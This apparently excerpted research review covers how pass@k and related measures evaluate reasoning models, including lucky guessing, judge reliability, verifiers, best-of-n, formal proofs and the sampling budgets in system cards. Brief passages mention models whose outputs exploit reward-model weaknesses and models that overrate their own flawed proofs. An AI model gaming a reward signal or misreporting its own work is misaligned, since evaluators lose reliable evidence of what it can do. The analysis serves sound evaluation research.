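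In later tests on three other base models, Zhang and colleagues found that power sampling recovered much less on MATH500, only 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Their baseline already used a temperature of 0.6, which explains part of the difference. But Karan and Du's result still recovers about 61% of the gain when measured from its own low-temperature baseline. On the 4B Qwen3 model, with eight runs per problem, power sampling solved 400 of the 500 problems at least once and ordinary sampling solved 408. Power sampling's higher pass@1 therefore came mainly from greater reliability on problems that ordinary sampling also solved.

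On the harder AIME problems, power sampling did no better overall than always taking the most probable token. The share of responses without a final answer rose from 12% to 22%, so the method may have failed partly because it handles long solutions badly. These base models may have been able to solve more AIME problems than they did, but favoring their most probable responses did not bring out any such ability.

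## Checks on whether rare correct answers are lucky

If a model solves a problem once in a thousand samples, it may have reasoned soundly, guessed, made two mistakes that cancelled out, or remembered the answer from its training data. The base model's lead at large k depends on such rare successes, so researchers have looked for ways to distinguish these cases.

### What guessing alone would score

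Many of the comparisons use the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, according to the Mathematical Association of America, which runs the contest. A uniformly random guess therefore has probability p = 0.001 of being correct on any problem. Repeated guessing gives a pass@k of 6% at k = 64, 12% at k = 128 and 63% at k = 1000.

With 1,024 random guesses per problem, the guesser would solve about 19 of a year's 30 AIME problems on average. Of the 7B models that Yue and colleagues compared on AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 problems and the RLVR model solved 19. Neither model picks its answers purely at random, but these totals alone do not rule out that a large share of the correct answers were guesses.

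A model may also guess better than uniformly. If partial work narrows the answer to 50 candidates, p rises to 0.02, and at least one of 128 guesses is correct 92% of the time. Guesses make up the largest share of correct answers on problems that a model rarely solves. If it reasons soundly in one sample out of 1,000 and guesses uniformly in the rest, half of its correct answers are guesses, compared with one in a thousand if it reasons soundly half of the time.

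On AIME 2025, a reinforcement-trained model's lead over its starting model shrank from 8.3 points at k = 8 to 1.2 at k = 128. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) attributes this to the small range of possible answers. On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of recent programming problems, the same model still led by 5 points at k = 128. Uniform guessing has too small an effect to explain the AIME result. If both models made a uniform guess in every sample, in addition to solving problems by reasoning, an otherwise constant lead would shrink only to 7.4 points. For it to shrink to 1.2, the guesses would have to be right about once in 60 samples. The starting model may instead have caught up by solving more problems.

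Guessing almost never works when the verifier checks a whole program with thorough tests. Even if every test has a yes-or-no answer, a program that answers at random passes 20 of them about once in a million tries. A lucky final answer is not enough to pass a formal proof checker, which examines every step. Unit tests can be too weak, though. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports that some programs passed the tests in another team's training data but failed the official tests.

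Yue and colleagues found crossings in programming too, so guessing cannot explain every crossing. But crossings are not universal there either. In *AceReason-Nemotron*, a 7B model led its starting model by about 10 points on LiveCodeBench v6 at every k from 1 to 1,024. That starting model had already learned from a stronger model's solutions, and the training that followed used a different recipe. Lucky guesses are unlikely to explain the different outcomes.

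### Reading the solutions by hand

Yue and colleagues chose problems that a model answered correctly in fewer than 5% of its samples. They read the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its final answer, for every correct answer and counted the problems with at least one sound chain.

For AIME 2024, they first removed problems that looked easy to guess. They asked the 7B base model for answers without reasoning and dropped each problem it got right occasionally, but less than about 5% of the time. They kept problems it often answered correctly, assuming these were easy. This left 18 of the 30 problems, and the pass@k curves on these still crossed.

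| Hard problems | Base model | RLVR model | 95% interval for the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 24 of 25 | 23 of 25 | 80% to 99.9% |
| AIME 2024, filtered | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 36% to 99.6% |
| Mathematics with diagrams | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 47% to 99.7% |

The base model had answered a seventh AIME problem, but Yue and colleagues left it out because the solution skipped steps and they could not classify it. The intervals are calculated as if the problems were a random sample of similar ones. On GSM8K, the audit is good evidence that most rare successes included real solutions. On AIME, where the dispute is sharpest, the audit covered only six problems, so the share of rare successes that included real solutions could be anywhere from about a third to nearly all.

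The audit also requires only one sound chain per problem. Suppose a model answers a problem correctly in 40 of 1,024 samples, but only one of the 40 is sound. The problem passes, but the chance of a sound solution is about 0.001 per sample rather than 0.04. Counting only sound solutions could therefore move a crossing to a much larger k, even if every problem passed.

Readers also have to decide what counts as sound reasoning. One of the two AIME solutions that Yue and colleagues print as correct concerns a town whose 900 residents own up to four kinds of things. The base model sets up the right equation on its first attempt, but arithmetic errors lead it to a negative number of residents. On its third attempt, it returns to the same equation, but adds the owners of each thing to get 1,924 instead of 2,024 and subtracts 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, giving the correct answer,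 73. A teacher might give most of the marks for the method, but a strict checker would reject the solution.

### Counting a success only if the reasoning is right

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) define CoT-Pass@k as the chance that at least one of k samples has both a correct answer and a correct chain of thought. They estimate it with the usual pass@k formula, counting a sample as correct only if it meets both conditions.

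Reading every chain by hand would have taken too long, so Wen and colleagues used an 8B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 as a judge. They prompted it to check each chain step by step for calculation errors, logical errors, misused concepts and missing steps, then answer yes or no. The model judged each chain three times, and the researchers report results for chains approved at least once, at least twice and all three times.

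Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, an RLVR-trained version of it. On pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained model and in places overtook it. On CoT-Pass@k, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The effect was less clear on MATH500 and AMC 2023, where the base model needed only a few tries. Training brought no improvement on Minerva. They suggest that Minerva's physics problems and free-form answers were too different from the training problems.

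Wen and colleagues also print solutions in which the base model reached the right answer by bad reasoning. In a problem about rhombuses whose corners lie on a hyperbola, the model wrongly assumes that the rhombus is a square, which would give 960, and then misplaces a corner, which halves the result to the correct answer, 480. In another solution, the model sets up equations for a tetrahedron, never solves them and states the correct answer, 104. It may have remembered that answer, since the problem is from AIME 2024, which took place before the model's release. Wen and colleagues give more weight to AIME 2025, which took place after the base model's training data ends.

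RLVR rewards only the final answer, but it can still favor sound reasoning. Suppose that sound chains lead to a correct answer 90% of the time and flawed chains 20% of the time. Sound chains then receive an above-average reward, so training makes them more frequent. Wen and colleagues prove this for a simplified version of GRPO with large groups of samples. However, a flawed chain that happens to reach the right answer receives the same reward as a sound one. After 180 steps of Wen and colleagues' training run, nearly all answers to the easier training problems were correct, but the judge still rejected the reasoning in a substantial share of them.

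### What the judge misses

The results depend on whether the judge notices bad reasoning. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested this on 720 correct solutions from two newer Qwen models. They made four altered copies of each solution and gave all five versions to the original judge and two larger models. The table shows the share each judge approved by majority verdict.

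| Version of the solution | Original 8B judge | Qwen3.6 | DeepSeek V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 90% | 98% | 93% |
| One number changed in the middle | 92% | 98% | 93% |
| Last quarter of the reasoning deleted | about 87% | about 92% | about 85% |
| Only the final answer changed | 71% | 34% | 18% |
| Same wrong answer inserted throughout | 62% | 54% | 25% |

The judges approved solutions with a changed number as often as the originals. The two larger judges usually rejected a wrong final answer, but they approved it more often when the reasoning contained the same wrong number, so their verdicts depended heavily on whether the reasoning and the answer agreed. CoT-Pass@k never counts a wrong answer, so the last two rows do not inflate it directly. The second and third rows matter more because those solutions have correct answers but damaged reasoning.

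However, one altered number in a long solution may be a harmless slip, and Taşaltı and colleagues did not check by hand whether each change affected later steps. A judge that misses such a slip might still detect a more serious error, such as treating a rhombus as a square.

Other experiments suggest that judges are too generous. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), the judge Qwen3-8B approved 64% of one set of answers when given them without the reasoning and 94% when given them with it, although only about 36% were correct. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) found that three leading models gave reasoning high marks for completeness even when large parts of it were missing.

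The judges rejected many solutions from older models. Qwen3.6 approved 62% of the correct answers from Qwen2.5 models, including the 32B base model that Wen and colleagues studied, and 95% of those from newer models. Pass@64 exceeded CoT-Pass@64 by an average of 19.7 points for the older models and 4.1 for the newer ones. Four judges gave nearly the same average for the older models, but this agreement doesn't show that they rejected the right solutions, since they may all penalize the same untidy style. The test with altered solutions can't show this either, because it used only solutions from newer models.

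Some solutions count as rejected only because the judge reached its token limit before giving a verdict. For one judge, these unfinished verdicts could account for up to 93% of the difference between the two scores on newer Qwen models.

CoT-Pass@k also shares pass@k's weakness that one success is enough. If a judge approves half of the flawed solutions that have a correct answer, a model that guesses uniformly on AIME still scores 40% at k = 1,024. Requiring three approvals per solution would reduce this to 12% if the verdicts were independent. But the same judge model gives all three verdicts, and if it misses an error once, it will probably miss it again.

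The printed examples show that some of the base model's correct answers came from bad reasoning. They do not show how many did, so the size of the trained model's lead in CoT-Pass@k is uncertain.

### Requiring more than one success

Another way to guard against lucky answers is to require repeated success. Dragoi and colleagues propose Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its samples. Cover@0.2, for example, is the share of problems that the model solves in at least 20% of its samples.

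Pass^k, the chance that all k samples succeed, is the strictest version for a given k. If c of n samples are correct, its estimate for a problem is C(c, k) / C(n, k). Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?*, connect it to pass@k through G-Pass@k, the chance that at least a fraction τ of k samples are correct. G-Pass@k equals pass@k when τ is close to zero, because one correct sample is then enough, and equals pass^k when τ is 1.

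The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose each model draws ten samples on each of four problems:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct samples on the four problems | 9, 2, 2, 1 | 10, 8, 0, 0 |
| Pass@1 | 35% | 45% |
| Pass@5 | 76% | 50% |
| Cover@0.2 | 75% | 50% |
| G-Pass@5 with τ = 0.6 | 25% | 50% |
| Cover@0.8 | 25% | 50% |
| Pass^5 | 12.5% | 31% |

Model A ranks higher if a few successes are enough, because it solves every problem at least once, but Model B ranks higher if the standard is reliability. Small samples make the thresholds noisy. A problem with a true success rate of exactly 0.2 reaches two successes in ten samples only 62% of the time, so Cover@0.2 would often leave it out.

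Models can score much lower when every sample must be correct. Liu and colleagues found that QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from 2024, solved 73% of a set of contest problems when it always took the most probable token, but only 40% when all 16 random samples had to be correct. DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 81% to 70%.

Repeated success is strong evidence against random guessing. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) calculates that someone guessing among five options gets ten out of ten right about once in ten million tries. But a model that applies the same wrong rule every time can also get ten out of ten right if its rule happens to lead to the correct option.

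### What Cover@τ does to the crossing

Dragoi and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with several RLVR algorithms. These included GSPO, a variant of GRPO, and KL-Cov, which keeps a model's outputs varied during training. The researchers tested the models on five kinds of mathematics problems that differed from the training problems.

| Model | Pass@1 | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 |
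|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLVR | 8.3% | 14.9% | 1.1% |
| GRPO | 17.9% | 22.7% | 12.0% |
| GSPO | 18.0% | 20.3% | 15.4% |
| KL-Cov | 28.3% | 33.6% | 23.3% |

All three trained models beat the original at both thresholds, and by a much larger ratio at 0.8. On one of the five tasks, which asks for probabilities, the original model clearly led in pass@k at large k. It also did very well on Cover@τ for thresholds below 0.01, but its score dropped sharply by τ = 0.025.

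Dragoi and colleagues prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds. The weights, k(1 − τ)^(k−1), are the same as in the crossing formula of *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*. At k = 1, all thresholds have equal weight. At k = 100, thresholds below 0.01 have 63% of the weight. No weight is negative, so if the base model overtakes the trained one in pass@k, it must also solve more problems at some Cover@τ threshold, usually a very low one. Cover@τ shows how low that threshold is, but the evaluator still has to decide whether success at that rate counts.

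### Lucky answers and unreliable models

A threshold excludes guessing only if it exceeds a guesser's success rate. The version of the probability task that resembles the training problems has only 30 distinct answers. Someone who guesses uniformly among them has p = 0.033 on every problem, so they get a perfect Cover@τ at τ = 0.025 and zero at τ = 0.05. On AIME, a threshold of 0.01 is ten times the uniform guessing rate.

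Higher thresholds also exclude successes that involve no guessing. If a model writes a valid formal proof once in a thousand samples, it gets no credit under Cover@τ at τ = 0.2, though the proof is as sound as one it could write every time. Similarly, threshold accounts of human ability do not credit a darts player who rarely hits the bull with the ability to hit it. This standard is reasonable for a user who will draw one sample, but, as Dragoi and colleagues acknowledge, it does not measure whether the reasoning was right.

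The direct test for lucky answers is to compare a model's success rate with the rate it would achieve without solving the problem. Uniform guessing on an AIME problem produces about one correct answer in 1,024 samples on average, and five or more only 0.4% of the time, so five correct answers are good evidence that the model is doing better than uniform guessing. But if the model is right in 0.5% of samples when it answers without any reasoning, it would get about five correct answers that way too. Yue and colleagues collected answers without reasoning to decide which problems to remove, and the same answers could serve as a baseline for each problem that remains.

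## Experiments on picking out the correct sample

Pass@k assumes a perfect verifier, but most real verifiers accept some wrong samples and reject some correct ones.

### False acceptances and rare successes

Suppose that a model solves a problem with probability p = 0.001, and that a verifier accepts every correct sample and 1% of the wrong ones. A thousand samples contain one correct sample on average, which the verifier accepts along with about ten wrong ones. The chance that an accepted sample is correct is

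0.001 / (0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) = 9.1%.

Drawing more samples adds correct and wrong acceptances in the same proportion, so this figure is the same at every budget. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the success rate of a system that submits a randomly chosen accepted sample. If a is the probability that a sample is both correct and accepted, and s is the probability that it is accepted at all, then with n samples

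chance of submitting a correct answer = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^n).

The second factor is the chance that the verifier accepts anything. It approaches 1 as n grows, which leaves a/s as a ceiling.

| Samples | Perfect verifier (pass@k) | Accepts 0.01% of wrong samples | Accepts 1% of wrong samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 9.5% | 6.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 61% | 9.1% |
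| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 91% | 9.1% |

At ten samples the three verifiers perform equally well, because they rarely accept anything. The difference between them appears at large budgets, where pass@k is highest, and it also depends on p. If the model solved the problem half the time, an accepted sample would be correct 99% of the time even with the worst of these verifiers.

False rejections do less harm when samples are plentiful. A verifier that accepts no wrong samples but only half of the correct ones just doubles the number of samples needed. But with a single sample, a false rejection loses the correct answer. Iyengar analyzed an agent that fixed 32.5% of a set of software issues on one attempt. Submitting only the fixes that a language model rated as at least 50% likely to be correct lowered that share to 25.1%.

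Checking each sample twice helps less than it would if the two checks made independent mistakes, because a verifier that accepts a wrong answer once tends to accept it again, and other verifiers tend to accept it too. With independent mistakes, the share of wrong samples accepted would fall from 1% to 0.01%, and 91% of accepted samples would be correct. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to MATH500 problems and found that a third of them had passed at least six of eight language models acting as judges. Taking the majority verdict of nine judge calls instead of one raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but it also raised the acceptance of wrong ones from 50.7% to 53.4%, and the final success rate barely changed. On GPQA science questions the judges' mistakes overlapped less, and nine calls raised the final success rate by as much as 4.8 percentage points.

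A judge that accepts half of the wrong answers can still be useful on problems that a model often solves. But when only one sample in 1,000 is correct (p = 0.001), a sample accepted by such a judge would be correct only 0.2% of the time.

### Majority votes and reward models

Majority voting submits the most common final answer among the samples. With enough samples, this is almost always the model's most likely answer, so voting finds a correct answer that appears 30% of the time if no wrong answer exceeds 5%, but fails if one wrong answer appears 40% of the time. A correct answer that appears once in a thousand samples has practically no chance of winning. Voting also requires answers that can match exactly, which rules out most programs and proofs.

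A reward model is trained to score answers and can serve as the verifier in best-of-n. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI built an early one for GSM8K, a benchmark introduced in the same paper. They drew 100 solutions to each training problem from a GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters and labeled each solution by its final answer. They trained another model of the same size to predict whether a solution was correct. Submitting the top-scoring solution out of 100 slightly outperformed a single answer from a fine-tuned model with 175 billion parameters.

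Accuracy rose until there were about 400 solutions per problem, and then it fell. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a larger search is more likely to turn up incorrect solutions that the verifier ranks highly. They got better results by taking a vote among the top-ranked solutions. This worked best with the top three to five of 100 solutions and with about the top 30 of 3,200.

Brown and colleagues found that accuracy levelled off rather than fell as samples were added. On the smaller Llama 3 model's samples for MATH, they tested majority voting, best-of-n with a reward model, and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but accuracy with the method that improved most rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. A single sample was correct 27% of the time, according to Iyengar's analysis of the same data, so selection had already gained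 about 14 points with 100 samples.

If the rare correct answers came from meaningless reasoning, a verifier would have nothing to detect, so Brown and colleagues read 105 GSM8K solutions with correct answers. They judged the reasoning sound in 96. On problems that the model solved at most 10% of the time, 11 of 15 solutions were sound, and three of the other four belonged to a problem with a wrong answer key. The reward model evidently failed to detect differences that a human reader could see, at least on these school-level problems.

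### Why best-of-n can get worse with more samples

On any one problem, drawing more samples never hurts a system that picks at random among accepted samples, but it can hurt best-of-n. As n grows, the selected sample tends to have a higher score, and the highest-scoring samples may be wrong.

For example, suppose that the top 0.1% of samples by score are wrong answers that exploit a weakness in the reward model. The next 10% are correct 80% of the time, and the remaining 89.9% are correct 1% of the time. The best of n samples comes from the top group with probability 1 − 0.999^n and from the bottom group with probability 0.899^n, so the chance that it is correct is

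0.8 × (0.999^n − 0.899^n) + 0.01 × 0.899^n.

| n | Best-of-n is correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 10 | 52% |
| 50 | 76% |
| 100 | 72% |
| 1,000 | 29% |

Drawing more samples mainly replaces poor answers with good ones up to about 45 samples, after which it mainly finds the one sample in a thousand that the reward model scores too highly.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) models best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answers and the highest-scoring wrong ones. If both kinds of score follow bell curves, accuracy can fall as n grows when the wrong answers' scores vary widely, even if correct answers score higher on average. The paper also derives a way to detect oversampling from the scores alone, without an answer key. *Whether or Where?* (2026) shows that a reward model affects best-of-n only through the chance that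 the sample at each rank is correct. A developer with one large pool of labeled samples can therefore calculate the accuracy for every n up to the pool's size and find where it peaks.

Best-of-n may still be close to the best available way of using an imperfect reward model. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) compares it with other methods that can only draw samples and score them. Some of these methods are better at maximizing the average reward, but none can improve on best-of-n by more than a logarithmic factor when the aim is to maximize the win rate, the chance of beating a competing model's answer. The win-rate result also applies to average reward when answers are simply right or wrong, because average reward is then a special case of win rate. A cleverer selection rule can therefore achieve only so much with the same scores, and the main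 way to improve is to get better scores.

### Weak unit tests

Unit tests accept or reject each program separately, so a developer can keep sampling until one passes. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured how often the accepted program is wrong. They used HumanEval's original tests as the verifier and the much larger test suite of HumanEval+ to decide whether a program was correct. They drew at least 200 samples per problem from each model, and ran a similar experiment on MBPP, another set of simple Python problems.

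One problem is to write a function that returns the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote a program that also converted decimals to whole numbers. The program passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers, but it failed the larger suite.

Among programs that passed the original tests, those written by weaker models were wrong more often. Resampling cannot raise a model's accuracy above the share of its passing programs that are correct. For several models, this share was lower than GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy, so no amount of resampling with these tests could have made them as accurate as GPT-4o.

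Iyengar describes a related result as a replication, but it measures something else, the share of wrong programs that pass the tests. This share rises with ability, from 1.5% for the small model Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Both findings can be true. For example, if a weak model writes correct programs 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong ones pass, 12% of its passing programs are wrong. If a strong model is correct 87% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, only 4% of its passing programs are wrong, even though its mistakes are much harder to catch.

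Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worthwhile when a wrong program does harm. They counted a correct program as +1, a wrong program that passed the tests as a loss, and no passing program as 0. With a loss of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four of the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they tested, even though they treated computation as free. With a high enough loss, it was best to make zero attempts.

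This is because problems differ in difficulty. With a loss of 4, an accepted program is worth submitting only if it is correct more than 80% of the time. If a developer knew this rate for each problem, it would be best to sample indefinitely on problems above 80% and skip the rest. A developer who doesn't know the rates can limit attempts instead, because problems still unsolved after a few tries are mostly hard ones.

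For example, suppose the model solves half of the problems with p = 0.5 and the other half with p = 0.001, and the tests pass 1% of wrong programs. The average value per problem is 0.22 with one attempt, peaks at 0.37 with four, and falls to −0.71 with a hundred. By then the model has solved nearly all the easy problems. On two-thirds of the hard ones it has produced a program that passes the tests, but that program is usually wrong.

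These numbers depend heavily on the tests and the model. Stroebl and colleagues found that false passes increased much more slowly for some models, which allowed far more attempts when the loss was small. Their tests were written by people, whereas a developer working on new code often has to rely on model-written tests. Such tests may reject correct programs as well as pass wrong ones.

### Combined verifiers

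Later researchers tried to build better verifiers out of imperfect ones. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, combined 33 reward models and language-model judges into a system called Weaver. Inaccurate verifiers can outweigh accurate ones in a simple average, so Weaver gives each verifier a weight based on its estimated accuracy. It estimates the accuracies from how often pairs of verifiers agree, and needs correct answers to only about 1% of the questions. The method assumes that verifiers make mistakes independently.

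The table gives results for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, sampled 100 times per question. The two MMLU sets contain multiple-choice exam questions.

| Questions | First sample | Majority vote | Weaver | Perfect verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 78.0% | 83.0% | 93.4% | 98.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.9% | 47.4% | 72.1% | 81.0% |
| MMLU College | 82.6% | 84.1% | 94.9% | 96.0% |
| MMLU Pro | 69.9% | 74.4% | 90.2% | 92.0% |
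| Average | 68.4% | 72.2% | 87.7% | 91.9% |

Weaver achieved 82% of the improvement that a perfect verifier would bring, compared with 16% for majority voting. Saad-Falcon and colleagues then trained a 400-million-parameter verifier to imitate Weaver, and it kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy while using a tiny fraction of the compute.

Weaver's success may not carry over to other questions. Iyengar used Weaver's published scores to choose among up to 64 samples from an older Llama model. This worked well on MATH500, where accuracy reached 93%, but on 646 GPQA questions the chosen answer was right only about 43% of the time, less often than with a single call to a randomly chosen judge. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also describe grouping questions by the observed share of correct samples before estimating the weights, but a user without the answers could not observe that share.

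### Models that check their own work

A model can also verify its own samples. The simplest way is to ask it to score each one, but it often gives most of them nearly the same score. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a programming example in which a model scored 12 of its 16 solutions 10 out of 10, although only four of the 16 were correct.

Singh and colleagues had models compare two solutions at a time instead. Their method pairs solutions that have had similar results so far. The model rates both solutions in each pair, and a clear win counts for more than a narrow one. On the hard problems in LiveCodeBench v6, an open OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters solved 40.2% with one sample and 63.9% when it used 48 comparisons to choose among 16 samples. On SWE-bench Lite, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resolved 26.3% of the issues with its first attempt. Choosing among eight attempts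 raised this to 28.3% when the model scored each attempt separately and 33.3% when it compared them in pairs, even though it saw only the issue and the proposed changes and could not run any code.

A verifier can get evidence by running code that the candidate's own account may lack. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one agent lists a task's requirements without seeing the candidate's work. Other agents then test the files the candidate left behind against each requirement. A check that fails to run never counts in the candidate's favor.

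They tested it on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents, with five attempts per task. A perfect verifier would have picked a successful attempt on 86 tasks. The new system did so on 80, compared with 74 for a method that used the same underlying model to score the written record of each attempt, and about 78 for the best published version of that method. Only 36 tasks had both successful and failed attempts, and on these the three methods picked a successful attempt 30, 24 and about 28 times.

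The figure of 80 is somewhat inflated, because Sun and colleagues gave credit whenever a successful attempt was among those tied for first place, while a user would have to break the tie. The ceiling may also be too high, since the system identified some solutions that had wrongly passed the benchmark's tests.

Written proofs are harder to verify, because there is no short answer to compare and no program to run. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek trained a model to write proofs and assess them. Before this training, a model asked to do both tended to call its proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found mistakes. The researchers first trained a verifier on proofs that mathematicians had graded 0, 0.5 or 1. A second verifier checked that the mistakes reported by the first were real, because the first could otherwise be rewarded for giving a bad proof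 the right grade for invented reasons. They then trained the proof-writing model to produce good proofs and grade its own proofs accurately.

On competition problems, the model starts with 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times. It takes the 64 best proofs, selects eight reviews of each, and writes a new proof in response to each review. This continues for up to 16 rounds, or until one proof passes all 64 checks. The maximum is roughly 8,000 proofs per problem and, if every proof gets 64 checks, half a million checks. Most of these proofs are revisions of earlier ones, so they are not independent samples and the pass@k formula does not apply.

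According to expert graders, the model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and 11 of the 12 from the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. It scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam, where the best human score was 90. Every fully solved problem had a proof that passed all 64 checks.

Requiring 64 passes is far stricter than taking a majority vote. If each check independently missed a mistake 90% of the time, a flawed proof would pass all 64 only 0.1% of the time. But if the checks all missed the same mistakes, a flawed proof would be as likely to pass all 64 as to pass one. The competition results suggest that shared errors were not a serious problem on these proofs, but the results include only 20 fully solved problems, counting four from a Chinese olympiad.

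*Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning made its verifiers better at grading proofs but no better at recognizing correct final answers. The paper concludes that current models often reward a solution's style rather than its mathematical validity.

By 2026, verifiers had closed most of the gap on some benchmarks, but mainly where correct samples were fairly common. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that Weaver had trouble with a set of difficult competition problems because so few of the samples were correct. If only one sample in 1,000 is correct (p = 0.001), a verifier that accepts every correct sample can accept only about one in 9,000 wrong samples if 90% of the samples it accepts are to be right.

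### Formal proofs

A proof checker such as Lean can meet this standard, because it should never accept an invalid proof of the statement it was given. So a single correct sample is enough, however small p is. Lean may reject a valid argument with a small coding error, or run out of time on a long one, but the model can generate another sample. Stroebl and colleagues therefore exempt proof checkers from their limit on resampling.

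PutnamBench contains 672 Putnam problems stated in Lean. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) reproduces its leaderboard from January 2026, which lists a budget for each system:

| System | Problems solved | Budget per problem |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM 7B | 4 | 4,096 samples |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 47 | 1,024 samples |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 86 | 184 samples |
| Ax-Prover | 91 | 1 attempt, with 100 tool calls on average |
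| Hilbert | 462 | 1,840 samples on average |
| Aleph Prover, $100 limit | 500 | $23 on average |
| Aleph Prover, $1,400 limit | 668 | $68 on average |

Lean checked every system's proofs, so the differences in results come from how well the systems generate proofs and from their sampling budgets, not from how well they select correct proofs. A large sampling budget did not make up for a weak generator. InternLM 7B drew 22 times as many samples as Goedel-Prover-V2 and solved 82 fewer problems.

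The budgets use different units. One Ax-Prover attempt is not comparable to one independent sample, because the agent can run Lean and repair its proof during the attempt. Some newer systems limit time instead. *MerLean-Prover* (2026), which uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, proved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition with a standard limit of four hours per problem.

Lean's guarantee covers only the formal statement, which may differ from the intended problem. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a benchmark of mathematical statements in Lean, lists the ways this happens. A missing bracket can change the meaning, and a translator may leave out a condition or write "there is" instead of "for every". Lean's own conventions can also cause errors. Its natural numbers include 0 and have no negatives, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and a statement copied symbol by symbol from a textbook may become false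 or trivially true.

*miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found such errors in miniF2F, the source of the Lean problems that Brown and colleagues used. Some of its formal statements are much easier than the original problems, yet a system gets full credit for proving them. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) looks for similar defects across Lean benchmarks, including problems that are false as stated.

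The risk is greater when an AI system translates the statement as well as proving it. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) discusses a Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. The AI had mistranslated the mathematics into Lean, so the proof that Lean accepted did not establish the intended result. Lean experts soon noticed the error, but the paper warns that such errors will become harder to spot as machine-written proofs grow longer and more numerous.

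More samples cannot correct a statement that was mistranslated into Lean, because every accepted proof proves the wrong thing. A large budget may even make this worse by giving the model more chances to find a loophole. But all k samples share the same statement, so a person who can read Lean has to check it only once.

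## The sampling budgets that developers and evaluators report

When an AI company releases a major model, it usually publishes a system card, which describes the tests it ran and the safety decisions it based on them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 cover more than 30 tests of dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity, biology and AI research. For most of these tests, the companies do not report how many attempts the model got, but when they do, the number is usually between four and eight per problem.

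Each company's scoring rules show what it counts in practice as a model being able to do something. They do not show that this standard is right, and the two companies sometimes apply different standards to the same test.

### Cybersecurity tests

In the table, OpenAI and Irregular, a security company that OpenAI engaged, tested GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1. The ExploitGym score and the first-attempt score on SRE-Bench come from noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an outside summary of the release. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives a pass mark for any of these tests.

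| Test | Tester | Attempts per problem | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | OpenAI | 5 | Steps reached in any attempt | 100% |
| ExploitBench | Anthropic | 5 in each of two modes | Average steps per attempt | 74% and 79% |
| SRE-Bench | OpenAI | 1 and 4 | Solved at least once | 88.0% and 99.2% |
| Firefox 147 | Anthropic | 5 | Share of attempts that succeed | 98.0% |
| OSS-Fuzz | Anthropic | Not stated | Grade from 0 to 1 | Top grade on 17 of about 830 targets |
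| ExploitGym | OpenAI | Not stated | Share of problems solved | 42.4% |
| Sandbox Bench | OpenAI | Not stated | Targets broken into | 10 of 22 |
| CyScenarioBench | Irregular | Not stated | Solved at least once, and average | 9 of 10, and 59% |
| FrontierCyber | Irregular | Not stated | Problems solved | 86 of 226 |

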